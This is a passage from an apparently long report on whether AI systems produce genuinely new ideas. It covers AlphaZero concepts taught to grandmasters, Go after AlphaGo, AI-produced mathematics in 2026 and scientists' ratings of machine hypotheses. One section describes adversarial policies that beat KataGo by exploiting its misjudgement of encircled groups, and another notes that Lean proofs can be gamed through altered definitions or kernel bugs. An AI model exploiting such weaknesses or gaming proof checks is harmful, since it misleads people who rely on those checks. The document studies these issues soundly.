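The transformer learned this judgement from 24 years of Stockfish's searching, and AlphaZero learned it from millions of games against itself. One could object that it is only stored calculation, but a grandmaster's intuition also comes from years of analysing games, and chess players call the result better understanding rather than faster thinking.

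### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

If AlphaZero understands chess better than people do, Deutsch would expect people to be able to learn what it has found. Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for ideas that people didn't already have, then tested whether four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, could learn them.

For a given position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred to a worse line from the same search. They recorded the network's internal activity at each step of both lines as lists of numbers, z⁺ and z⁻, and looked for a set of weights v, most of them zero, such that

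v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

The weights then pick out a candidate, something more present in the good line than in the bad one. Many of these candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find useful ones, the researchers used them to teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. They kept a candidate only if examples of it helped this student play new positions of the same type, which removed 97.6 percent of them. They then discarded 27 percent of the rest because the network's activity on human games could account for them about as well as its activity on AlphaZero's own games.

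Each grandmaster studied three or four of the remaining concepts without being told what they were. They solved four puzzles for each concept, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles that used the same concepts.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, tempting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The apparently wasted move was useful because the pawn's advance weakened the black king's defences. White could later come out ahead by giving up a queen for a bishop and a knight, a trade that usually loses.

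All four improved. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles (25 percent) before the lesson and 24 of 51 (47 percent) after it. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. The best evidence comes from a grandmaster who solved none of 12 puzzles before the lesson and five after it.

The study had no control group, so the grandmasters may have improved for reasons other than learning the concepts. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the grandmasters may have started looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and call the result a proof of concept. They also selected concepts that were easy to teach to a network, so the study is little evidence of whether AlphaZero has concepts that people could never learn.

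Even so, the results fit Deutsch's view that people can follow what a machine discovers. They also fit the objection to that view, because the grandmasters learned from about a dozen examples what human players had apparently missed for centuries.

### Human Go after AlphaGo

Evidence from Go covers far more players. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. They measured quality with KataGo, an open-source program built on AlphaGo Zero's methods:

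quality = 100 − (win rate of KataGo's move − win rate of the human's move)

If KataGo gave its own choice a 54 percent chance of winning and the human's choice 51 percent, the human's move scored 97. The researchers measured novelty by finding the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody had played before. Games in which that move came earlier counted as more novel.

The quality of human players' Go moves barely changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier. Before AlphaGo, a novel move scored on average about 0.6 points lower than a familiar one, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. The difference then shrank to about 0.1 points.

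Memorising the programs' moves can't explain all of the players' improvement. Quality also rose among the 60 percent of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, among replies to an opponent who had just departed from it, and after move 20, by which point 99 percent of games had reached a new sequence. However, KataGo does the grading and may undervalue some good moves.

The timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused the change. *Computers and chess masters* describes a better comparison. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The article also cites work that found the gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years.

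Decades of full-time study before 2016 produced almost no improvement in professional Go. Players still had much to learn, and they learned some of it quickly once they had a better teacher. Someone who looked at the plateau in 2015 might have concluded that they had nearly reached the limit of the game. Human progress can evidently stall well short of what is possible, and even of what humans themselves can do.

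### Amateurs who beat superhuman programs

Go also provides the best evidence that a superhuman program can have poor judgement. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained only to find weaknesses in KataGo. It beats KataGo, even though ordinary amateurs can beat it.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker's best strategy is to build a small group, let KataGo surround it with a ring of stones, and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. This happened even when KataGo searched ten million positions before each move, so the problem was how it evaluated positions, and more speed did not fix it.

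One of the researchers, a strong amateur named Kellin Pelrine, learned the trick and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Whether KataGo still counts as superhuman depends on the task: it would beat any professional who played normally, but it isn't better than the best humans at beating every opponent.

KataGo's developer tried to fix the problem by adding positions from these attacks to the training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the results by training new attackers. One of them won 65 percent of its games against the version from December 2023. The developer then added more positions. Another attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring, still won 56 percent of its games against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo used 65,536 simulations a move. The defences made attacks harder but didn't remove the weakness, and a person can easily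 handle all these positions.

A human player who lost a game this way would probably understand the general idea and watch for rings of any size. KataGo had seen many examples and still hadn't learned it reliably. People could therefore still learn from fewer examples than a program they couldn't beat at normal play.

### Games come with rules, a goal and data

AlphaZero improved without human teachers because its designers could give it a perfect simulator of each game. The rules determine what happens after every move and who has won at the end, and the program can play as many games as it has time for.

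DeepMind removed part of this help in 2019 with MuZero, which learned to predict the consequences of its moves instead of calculating them from the rules. It played chess about as well as AlphaZero. But it still had a fixed goal and could learn from millions of games. Mathematics has some of the same advantages, since a program can check a formal proof, but most sciences don't.

The training method has a limited counterpart to noticing an anomaly. When a game ends differently from what the network predicted, training adjusts the network to reduce the error. The method does not need to test whether the rules are wrong or the board is faulty. The search also selects which line of play to examine next, but AlphaZero examines each position in about one eighty-thousandth of a second, so a poor choice wastes very little time.

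A chemist whose mixture turns the wrong colour may have a wrong theory or a dirty flask. She has no rulebook to settle which it is, so she has to decide what to test, and each test might take a week.

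## Mathematics produced by machines in 2026

Unlike chemists, mathematicians rarely need laboratory data. They need conjectures, constructions and arguments, and software can check any proof written out in enough detail. Researchers can therefore use mathematics to test whether a machine can form useful hypotheses without also testing whether it can choose experiments. Developers can also train models on whether their proofs pass the check, much as AlphaZero was trained on the result of each game.

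In 2026 language models settled several well-known open problems. The one best documented by outside mathematicians is the unit distance problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946 and an unreleased OpenAI model solved in May. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the proof and includes a personal assessment from each of its nine authors. OpenAI asked for the paper, but all nine work elsewhere.

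### Points exactly one unit apart

The problem is to find the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points on a flat sheet. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n (OpenAI, 2026).

Erdős got more pairs from the grid by counting points that are farther apart. If neighbouring points are 1 apart, every point well inside the grid has eight others at distance √5, because 5 = 1² + 2². At distance √1105, or about 33, it has 32 others. A large grid of n points therefore has about 16n pairs at that distance, and shrinking the whole grid makes the distance 1.

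The number 32 comes from factorisation. If the point (a, b) stands for the complex number a + bi, then 5 is (2 + i)(2 − i), 13 is (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i) and 17 is (4 + i)(4 − i). Since 1105 = 5 × 13 × 17, choosing one factor from each pair and multiplying the three gives a point at distance √1105 from zero. There are eight ways to choose, and quarter turns give four versions of each. Every further prime of this kind doubles the total, but it also lengthens the distance, so the grid has to be much larger. Erdős's grids therefore give only about

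n^(1 + c / log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that nobody could do much better. For any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.001, he expected the number of pairs to stay below n^1.001 once n was large enough. Most experts agreed with him, though the best upper limit anyone had proved, in 1984, was about n^(4/3).

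### The construction

The OpenAI model proved that some fixed exponent above 1 is possible. It replaced the numbers a + bi with a sequence of increasingly large number systems. In a system of size f, every number has f complex coordinates instead of one, and a single prime can break into f pairs of factors. The simplified proof uses the prime 101. There are 2^f ways to choose one factor from each pair, so the number of choices grows with f without any new primes. Not every choice corresponds to a number in the system, but a counting argument shows that enough of them lead to one. This produces a large set of numbers whose coordinates are all at distance exactly 1 from zero.

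To get points on a flat sheet, one takes all the numbers whose coordinates lie within a fixed window and keeps only the first coordinate of each. Any two numbers that differ by a special number then land exactly one unit apart. The construction gives at most A^f points and at least about B^f pairs, where A and B don't depend on f. The exponent is therefore about

log B / log A

If B is larger than A, this is above 1 and stays there as f grows. For example, if A were 100 and B were 110, it would be about 1.02. B is larger only if the numbers stay densely packed as the systems grow, and Golod and Shafarevich showed in 1964 that suitable systems exist.

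According to OpenAI, the model was general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics, and the company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. The model generated the mathematical argument in one attempt. People then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model itself chose to look for a counterexample, to use other number systems and to let their size grow.

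The mathematicians made the argument simpler and stronger. The model had used many primes and a delicate balance between two quantities, but Will Sawin of Princeton noticed that one prime was enough. In Alon and colleagues' worked example, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10^-38. Senger (2026) reports in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* that Sawin soon raised it to 1.014. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. This version assumes two older published theorems.

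### What the mathematicians thought was new

All the tools already existed. Alon and colleagues trace the main ones to earlier papers in number theory and say that the new element was letting the number systems grow.

Sawin explains why specialists could easily have missed this. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one number system and let the window grow. Every system then gives essentially the same bound as the grid, so nothing suggests that the choice of system matters. Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at Toronto, had briefly looked for a counterexample using many systems of limited size. He thought of letting the size grow, but he calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often fails after a lot of work.

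Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, thinks a human discoverer would have needed an unlikely combination of traits. This person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove what Erdős believed, expect something useful from other number systems, and know the relevant theory well enough to finish. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that a group with the nine authors' combined expertise would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled it a month earlier to look for one. But nobody had a reason to do so, and telling the group to look for a counterexample would have revealed a large part of the solution.

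The number theorist Arul Shankar read the model's chain of thought, the text it generated while working. Most of it consisted of attempts to build a counterexample using ideas from many areas of mathematics. When one began to work, the model pursued it methodically. Shankar concludes that such models can have "original ingenious ideas". However, Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new".

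### Success rates

Wood warns that a single success doesn't show how often models give incorrect proofs. Measuring that requires a fixed set of problems.

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult math problems from the research institute Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5 percent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are for different sets of problems, because a June 2026 revision that dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems reduced the tier from 50 problems to 43.

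The errors can't explain much of the rise. Even if they had made 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems unanswerable, a score of 5 percent on all the problems would have been only about 9 percent on the answerable ones. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded the original problems.

Models score far lower on problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests models on 68 problems that Bloom picked from 652 still open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3 percent. Attempting all 68 costs at most $20,400, so each solution cost no more than about $10,000.

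Bloom chose problems whose solutions would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person found them. According to Epoch AI, he estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. The test excludes problems that models had already solved by August, so it includes only those they had failed to solve or not yet tried.

In August, OpenAI published ten results from an early version of GPT-6 Astra. Generating the text needed for the solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total at an existing model's prices, according to a statement quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. The model's success rate can't be inferred from these results because OpenAI chose which ten to publish.

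Some claims of novelty have also been wrong. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to Dataconomy, the model had only found solutions already in the literature, and Weil removed the post. Experts who read the ten results of August 2026 told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

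### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. For about 90 years mathematicians had wondered whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth flow can break down in this way.

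The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on all six Millennium problems that were still open. As many as 10,000 agents worked at once for about 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens (fragments of text) on Navier–Stokes alone. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need more than 700 years to read that much text.

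In the proof, a smooth outside force drives a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex spirals inwards and spins faster as its core shrinks. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, using models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explains in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term* that their work built on a construction by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI began its attempt after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. It says that its agents saw none of Buckmaster and Alpöge's unpublished work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. This makes it hard to judge how much of the approach originated with the agents.

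Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed the proof was correct but had learned little from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University says in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that the 166-page manuscript "is not written for humans", but he expects it to help the field after serious rewriting.

### What a proof checker can establish

OpenAI also published a Lean version of the Navier–Stokes proof. A small program called the kernel checks that each step in a Lean proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Programmers have written several kernels in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others, as Hindustan Times explains in *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

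Even a perfect kernel can't check whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about. Someone could change a definition deep in the code and make a famous conjecture trivially true. In November Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London listed four questions to ask about an AI-produced Lean proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises them: whether the formal statement matches the informal one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel.

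A Lean proof can also fail to match the written proof it accompanies. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who show that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to its written proof. The theorem may well be true, but when the two proofs don't match, a successful check of the Lean code is no evidence that the written argument works.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counts 706 results, and Quanta Magazine counts 377, most of them from a single prompt. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors. Five weeks later, Buzzard noted that nobody had yet run the software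 needed to answer his last two questions for many of the results.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge announced the most famous result of the year, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers. Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes lie below a given number, and the hypothesis implies that the true count stays as close to this estimate as possible.

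He released about 17 million lines of Lean but no readable paper. The next day members of the Lean community certified that the code proves the standard formal statement of the hypothesis. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo, including one with a second, independently written kernel, and found no errors. On 25 November Anthropic staff and Claude posted a shorter version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

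People could verify the proof long before they could explain it. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November but still relied on 13 intermediate claims that it didn't prove. Alpöge admitted he wasn't yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

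Alpöge says he chose the approach. He knew a simplified setting in which two quite different ideas, one of them new, worked together, and he steered Claude towards a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then supplied key steps. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes Alpöge's favourite example. The argument chains together many transformations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested that for a sum of length X, the chain should have length √X. Alpöge thought this would astonish other mathematicians.

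That suggestion is a hypothesis in this report's sense, and apparently a very useful one. However, the account comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude. Outsiders have so far checked the proof, but not his account of how he and Claude found it.

### Search or new ideas?

Much of this record fits the view that models search a huge stock of known techniques and persistently combine them. The unit distance proof used existing tools. Two of the August results relied on other people's recent ideas, and human work came very close to the Navier–Stokes result. Even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis draws on most of the last 50 years of number theory, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, as Torres reports.

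But people also make discoveries by combining known techniques. Daniel Litt, another of the nine authors, compares the unit distance solution to Zeev Dvir's proof of the finite field Kakeya conjecture and Hao Huang's proof of the sensitivity conjecture. Dvir and Huang each settled a well-known problem with a short, clever argument, and few mathematicians would say that they had merely searched. A combination of known techniques can be a new idea, so it makes more sense to ask how surprising a combination a machine can find.

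Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist who also contributed to the paper, has an informal way to measure this. He imagines giving an expert a series of hints, each written as briefly as possible in bits, until the expert can reconstruct the proof. An expert without the hints could try every possible series, so the difficulty of the proof is roughly

2^k + t

where k is the total length of the hints in bits and t is the time the expert needs once they have them. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. This takes only one bit, though Gowers thinks it should count for more because nearly everyone expected the conjecture to be true. He guesses that the whole series is fairly short. He thinks a much longer one would be necessary for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of a related Erdős problem, about how many different distances n points must have between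 them. He stresses that this is speculation.

The formula also suggests how much speed alone could achieve. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible series of hints, so a machine that tries a million times as many gains only about 20 bits. If a proof needed 200 bits of hints, no realistic increase in speed would let a machine find it by trying every series. To find such proofs regularly, a machine would have to be better at guessing which hints to try first, which would be an improvement in quality.

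By this measure, the unit distance result is weak evidence of better ideas, because the hints were short and the model could try many things. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis might be much stronger evidence, but nobody can estimate the hints it needed until someone understands the proof. Alpöge would also deserve part of the credit, since he supplied the first hints. Gowers sees no obvious sign that models explore possible hints less efficiently than people do, and he expects models to soon solve many problems that people can't dismiss as easier than they looked.

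Another kind of evidence would be a new definition or method that other mathematicians adopt for problems it wasn't made for. Guth and Katz's tools, for instance, led to solutions of many other problems. The unit distance construction has had less influence so far. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) is one of several attempts to improve the exponent. But Sawin found serious obstacles to using the method on two closely related problems, the one Guth and Katz studied and the unit distance problem in three dimensions. OpenAI says in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the result has inspired further work. It is too early to apply this test to the Riemann proof.

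Even widespread adoption of a concept wouldn't prove that a machine had invented it. Wood points out that colleagues assume a person who doesn't cite an earlier paper hasn't read it, whereas a language model is in some sense familiar with all earlier papers. Someone would therefore have to search the literature before crediting the model with a new concept. If mathematicians spent years extracting a clear concept from millions of lines of Lean, it might also be partly their own invention.

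### Who chose the problems

People posed all the famous problems in this record. Erdős asked about unit distances in 1946, Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and the Clay Mathematics Institute made its list in 2000. People also decided which problems the models should work on. OpenAI turned to Navier–Stokes because of a rumour about two human researchers. Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warns that mathematicians may stop sharing promising directions if a rumour is enough to set off a massive AI effort.

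Litt says that a mathematician follows personal curiosity, picks a few questions and tries to understand them deeply, whereas the best autonomous results from AI have come from running models through whole lists of problems and keeping whatever they solve. He adds that in his own field, algebraic and arithmetic geometry, many people work on long research programmes rather than single problems, and that AI had made little difference there by May.

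Models choose intermediate questions while working on a problem, such as whether a chain of length √X would be enough, but I don't know of a case in which a model posed a new problem that mathematicians then took up for its own sake. In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) invited people to use AI to improve human understanding of mathematics, but he supplied the question himself. Gowers guesses that AI will soon reach a high level at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. Lean can't check whether a question is interesting, so mathematicians would have to judge that themselves, as scientists already do with hypotheses that machines propose in experimental fields.

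## Machine hypotheses judged by scientists

An idea about bacteria has to be tested by experiment, not with a proof checker. Because experiments can take years, researchers who study machine hypotheses often ask experts to rate them instead. In the best-known case, no rating was necessary because the scientists who posed the question already had the experimental answer but had not yet published it.

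### Heads without tails

Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a head, which is a protein shell with DNA inside, and a tail that fastens onto a bacterium and injects the DNA. Each kind of tail fits only certain bacteria, so the tail largely determines which species a phage can infect.

Bacterial chromosomes also contain stretches of DNA that parasitize phages, called phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or PICIs. An ordinary PICI does little until a phage infects the cell, then packs copies of itself into heads that the phage has made. José Penadés and Tiago Costa of Imperial College London study cf-PICIs, an unusual type that makes its own heads. The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?* explains that cf-PICIs have no genes for tails. A head without a tail can't get its DNA into a new cell, yet cf-PICIs turn up in many bacterial species,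 where they carry genes that make infections worse or make the bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

The London group's experiments showed that cf-PICI heads attach to the tails of many different phages, including tails floating free outside the cell. A cf-PICI can enter *E. coli* with a tail from a phage that infects *E. coli*, or a different species with a different tail.

Before publishing this, the group put the question to Co-Scientist, a system Google built on its Gemini language model. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that after two days the system's top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with diverse phage tails and so reach more hosts. Penadés was surprised enough to ask Google whether it had access to his computer.

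### A tournament of hypotheses

Co-Scientist consists of several agents that run the same model with different instructions, and a supervisor that decides how much computing power each agent gets. One agent reads papers on the web and writes hypotheses, sometimes by simulating a debate between experts. Another acts as a peer reviewer. It breaks each hypothesis into its assumptions, checks them separately, and looks for published observations that the hypothesis would explain better than existing accounts do.

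The surviving hypotheses enter a tournament, in which a ranking agent compares them in pairs. Each new hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1,200, the kind of rating used in chess. The agent judges the top-ranked hypotheses through debates of several turns and the rest through a single comparison. A hypothesis rated 1,400 should beat one rated 1,200 about 76 percent of the time. The agent pairs similar hypotheses more often, which helps to separate close rivals.

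Another agent combines, simplifies or varies the leading hypotheses. Its versions enter the tournament alongside the originals, so a bad revision does no harm. A separate agent collects recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' instructions. For example, if only 90 percent of reviews mention that a proposed drug can't pass from the blood into the brain, this agent makes sure that every later review includes a check for the problem. The system improves during a run without changing the underlying model.

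This resembles AlphaZero's self-play, except that a language model picks the winner of each debate, whereas the rules of chess determine who wins a game. Gottweis and colleagues found that ratings rose with more computation across 203 research goals and showed no sign of levelling off. This means the model judged later hypotheses to be better, not necessarily that they were true more often.

In a small test, human experts ranked the output of four systems on 11 biomedical problems without knowing which system had produced which. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking. The experts rated its output 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact.

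Gottweis and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The reviewing agent gave already published ideas an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without web search and 2.38 with it. A language model without search evidently rates many old ideas as new, even though the papers they come from may have been in its training data.

Laboratory tests are better evidence than debates. In one test, scientists asked Co-Scientist which changes in gene regulation might drive liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue, and experts picked three of its top-ranked answers. Drugs aimed at two of the three reduced scarring in small lab-grown pieces of human liver tissue without poisoning the cells. One of the drugs, vorinostat, was already sold as a cancer treatment. The experts who chose what to test deserve some of the credit. Nature Asia reports that the developers of Co-Scientist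 and of Robin, a similar system described in *Nature* on the same day, intend a scientist to stay involved throughout.

### What Co-Scientist had to work with

Gottweis and colleagues say that Co-Scientist had only "minimal background information" about cf-PICIs. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the London group gave it the research question and the introduction and reference list from their paper. The answer can't have been in its training text, because the group had held back the results while a patent was pending.

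But earlier papers contained most of the parts. In 2017 *Pirating conserved phage mechanisms promotes promiscuous staphylococcal pathogenicity island transfer* described two species of *Staphylococcus* whose PICIs differed in only three of 13,847 letters of DNA, and argued that such islands probably cross between species all the time by exploiting machinery that many phages share. Biologists also knew that a PICI can use several phages as helpers, as *Phage-mediated horizontal gene transfer and its implications for the human gut microbiome* mentions. Most important, Co-Scientist had a 2023 paper in which Penadés's group stated, in the title, that these elements steal phage tails to spread.

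The remaining step was to drop the group's 2023 assumption that a cf-PICI could only take tails from a phage infecting the same cell, which would have limited it to that phage's hosts. Co-Scientist's hypothesis may have come from rejecting this assumption or from failing to account for it. Newcomers to a field sometimes solve problems in the second way, because they don't know what the experts believe. That can produce a good hypothesis once, but doing it regularly requires being able to tell which assumptions are worth dropping.

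Maria Liakata, who studies language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons she wasn't surprised that an AI could combine existing information into new knowledge, but she called the Google study "more of a showcase paper". By the measure Gowers proposed for proofs, Co-Scientist probably needed few hints, and the introduction and the 2023 paper supplied most of them.

Comparing two days with several years is also misleading, because the group spent much of that time on experiments and Co-Scientist did none. Its list had other plausible entries. The London group assessed the top five in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* and reported that some had opened new lines of research. The scientists could tell that the first was correct because they had already done the experiments. Still, if they had had the list at the beginning and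 started at the top, they might have saved a great deal of time.

### Ratings from 6,749 scientists

One success, on a question chosen because its answer was known, can't show how good machine hypotheses usually are. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Chicago, is the largest attempt to find out. The researchers invited ratings from the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. For each paper, a language model extracted the puzzle, its background and the authors' own hypotheses. The researchers discarded background that gave those hypotheses away, and 26 language models then proposed new ones. Each author received five that differed clearly from one another and rated them for novelty, feasibility,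 probability of being true, and how willing the author would be to adopt them. The study collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists.

To compare the ideas themselves, Bao and colleagues converted every hypothesis into a list of numbers, using a program that gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Models that answer without first writing out their reasoning produced hypotheses that clustered together, even when the models came from different companies. Hypotheses from reasoning models covered a wider range. The study found no reliable difference in range between reasoning models and people.

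This limits what speed can do for the older kind of model. A thousand fast copies that keep having the same idea are not much better than one. The same goes for mistakes, as Bao and colleagues illustrate with a simulation in which each study reports

estimate = true effect + shared bias + independent error

Averaging 100 studies cuts the independent error to a tenth of its size in one study. Adding more studies doesn't reduce the shared bias, which in the simulation comes from everyone using similar AI.

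A *null hypothesis* claims that there is no effect, difference or relationship, for example that a vitamin doesn't speed recovery from a cold. Scientists propose few of these, but every model proposed even fewer, including two that could search the web. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the training text, which leaves out failed experiments because journals prefer to publish positive results. Gottweis and colleagues list the same lack of negative results among Co-Scientist's limitations.

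Bao and colleagues also argue that a null hypothesis, the claim that two things are unrelated, is interesting only if people expected a relationship. Countless null hypotheses are true, such as that vitamin C doesn't affect the tides, so to pick out a useful one you need to know what the field takes for granted.

The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning, an increase of 0.1 went with a probability rating about a third of a point higher, out of nine, and a novelty rating about a third of a point lower. The scientists had already tested their own hypotheses, and if the data had supported them, a similar hypothesis really was more likely to be true. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because they were more willing to adopt similar ideas even after the analysis controlled for their ratings of novelty, feasibility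 and probability.

So these judges would be harder on a truly unfamiliar machine hypothesis than on a familiar one. Replacing them with language models doesn't help. When Bao and colleagues asked three models to rate the hypotheses on the same scale, no model's ratings correlated with the scientists' at more than 0.35, so they accounted for at most 12 percent of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The models rated nearly every hypothesis a little above the middle of the scale.

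Human judgement is noisy too. In records from 46 conferences, two reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent. A small model that Bao and colleagues trained on the scientists' ratings did slightly better. In biology, it picked the hypothesis that a scientist had rated as more novel 69 percent of the time. A machine can apparently learn scientists' present taste in hypotheses from enough examples, but that taste doesn't determine which hypotheses about bacteria or colds are true.

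### Carrying the ideas out

Experiments by Chenglei Si and his colleagues show how much the ratings of research ideas can differ from their results. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), they paid 49 researchers $300 each to write an idea on one of seven topics in language processing, with $1,000 bonuses for the best five. A language model produced about 4,000 rough ideas per topic, and a program removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Another model rewrote all the entries in one style so that reviewers couldn't recognise the machine's prose. 79 experts wrote 298 reviews, according to New Atlas' *AIs generate more novel and exciting research ideas than human experts*. They rated the machine's ideas as significantly more novel and exciting than the human ones, and about as feasible.

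A year later, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) tested whether this advantage would last. Si's team assigned ideas at random to 43 researchers, who carried them out and wrote up the results, and other experts reviewed the finished work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the average scores changed between the proposal and the completed project:

| Score | Machine ideas | Human ideas |
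|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The machine's ideas scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness as proposals, and the human ideas scored 4.83. As finished projects, they scored 4.13 and 4.78. The machine's lead had disappeared, though the final difference is too small to be sure that the human ideas were better. Reviewers of a proposal have to guess whether a method will work, while reviewers of a finished project can see the results.

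Part of the fall may come from choosing the best of many ideas. Suppose chance and real quality contribute equally to how good an idea looks. The best-looking of 100 ideas will then be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, and half of this lead will be luck, which disappears when someone tries the idea. A person who picks the best of three starts with a lead of only 0.85 and loses about 0.4.

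But this can't explain everything. In the example, the winner of 100 keeps a real lead of 1.25 and the winner of three keeps about 0.4, so the winner of 100 should still turn out better, but the machine's ideas did not. Either its average idea was worse than the average human one, or its ranking favoured ideas that merely sounded good. Speed provides more ideas to choose from, but this helps little if the chooser can't recognise a good one.

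The study covered only one field and a model from 2024. Newer models might do better, and bad ideas waste less time in a field where each test takes an afternoon than in one where it takes a year.

### Nine hundred agents and a journal

*Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) describes a more recent experiment on alphaXiv, a website for discussing preprints. Between August and November 2026, about 900 AI agents from 35 laboratories read papers, proposed hypotheses, ran computational experiments and posted 936 manuscripts with their code and data. People ran the laboratories and chose the models, broad topics and budgets. The agents exchanged almost 9,500 messages, publicly withdrew claims that turned out to be wrong, and wrote, edited and reviewed articles for their own journal.

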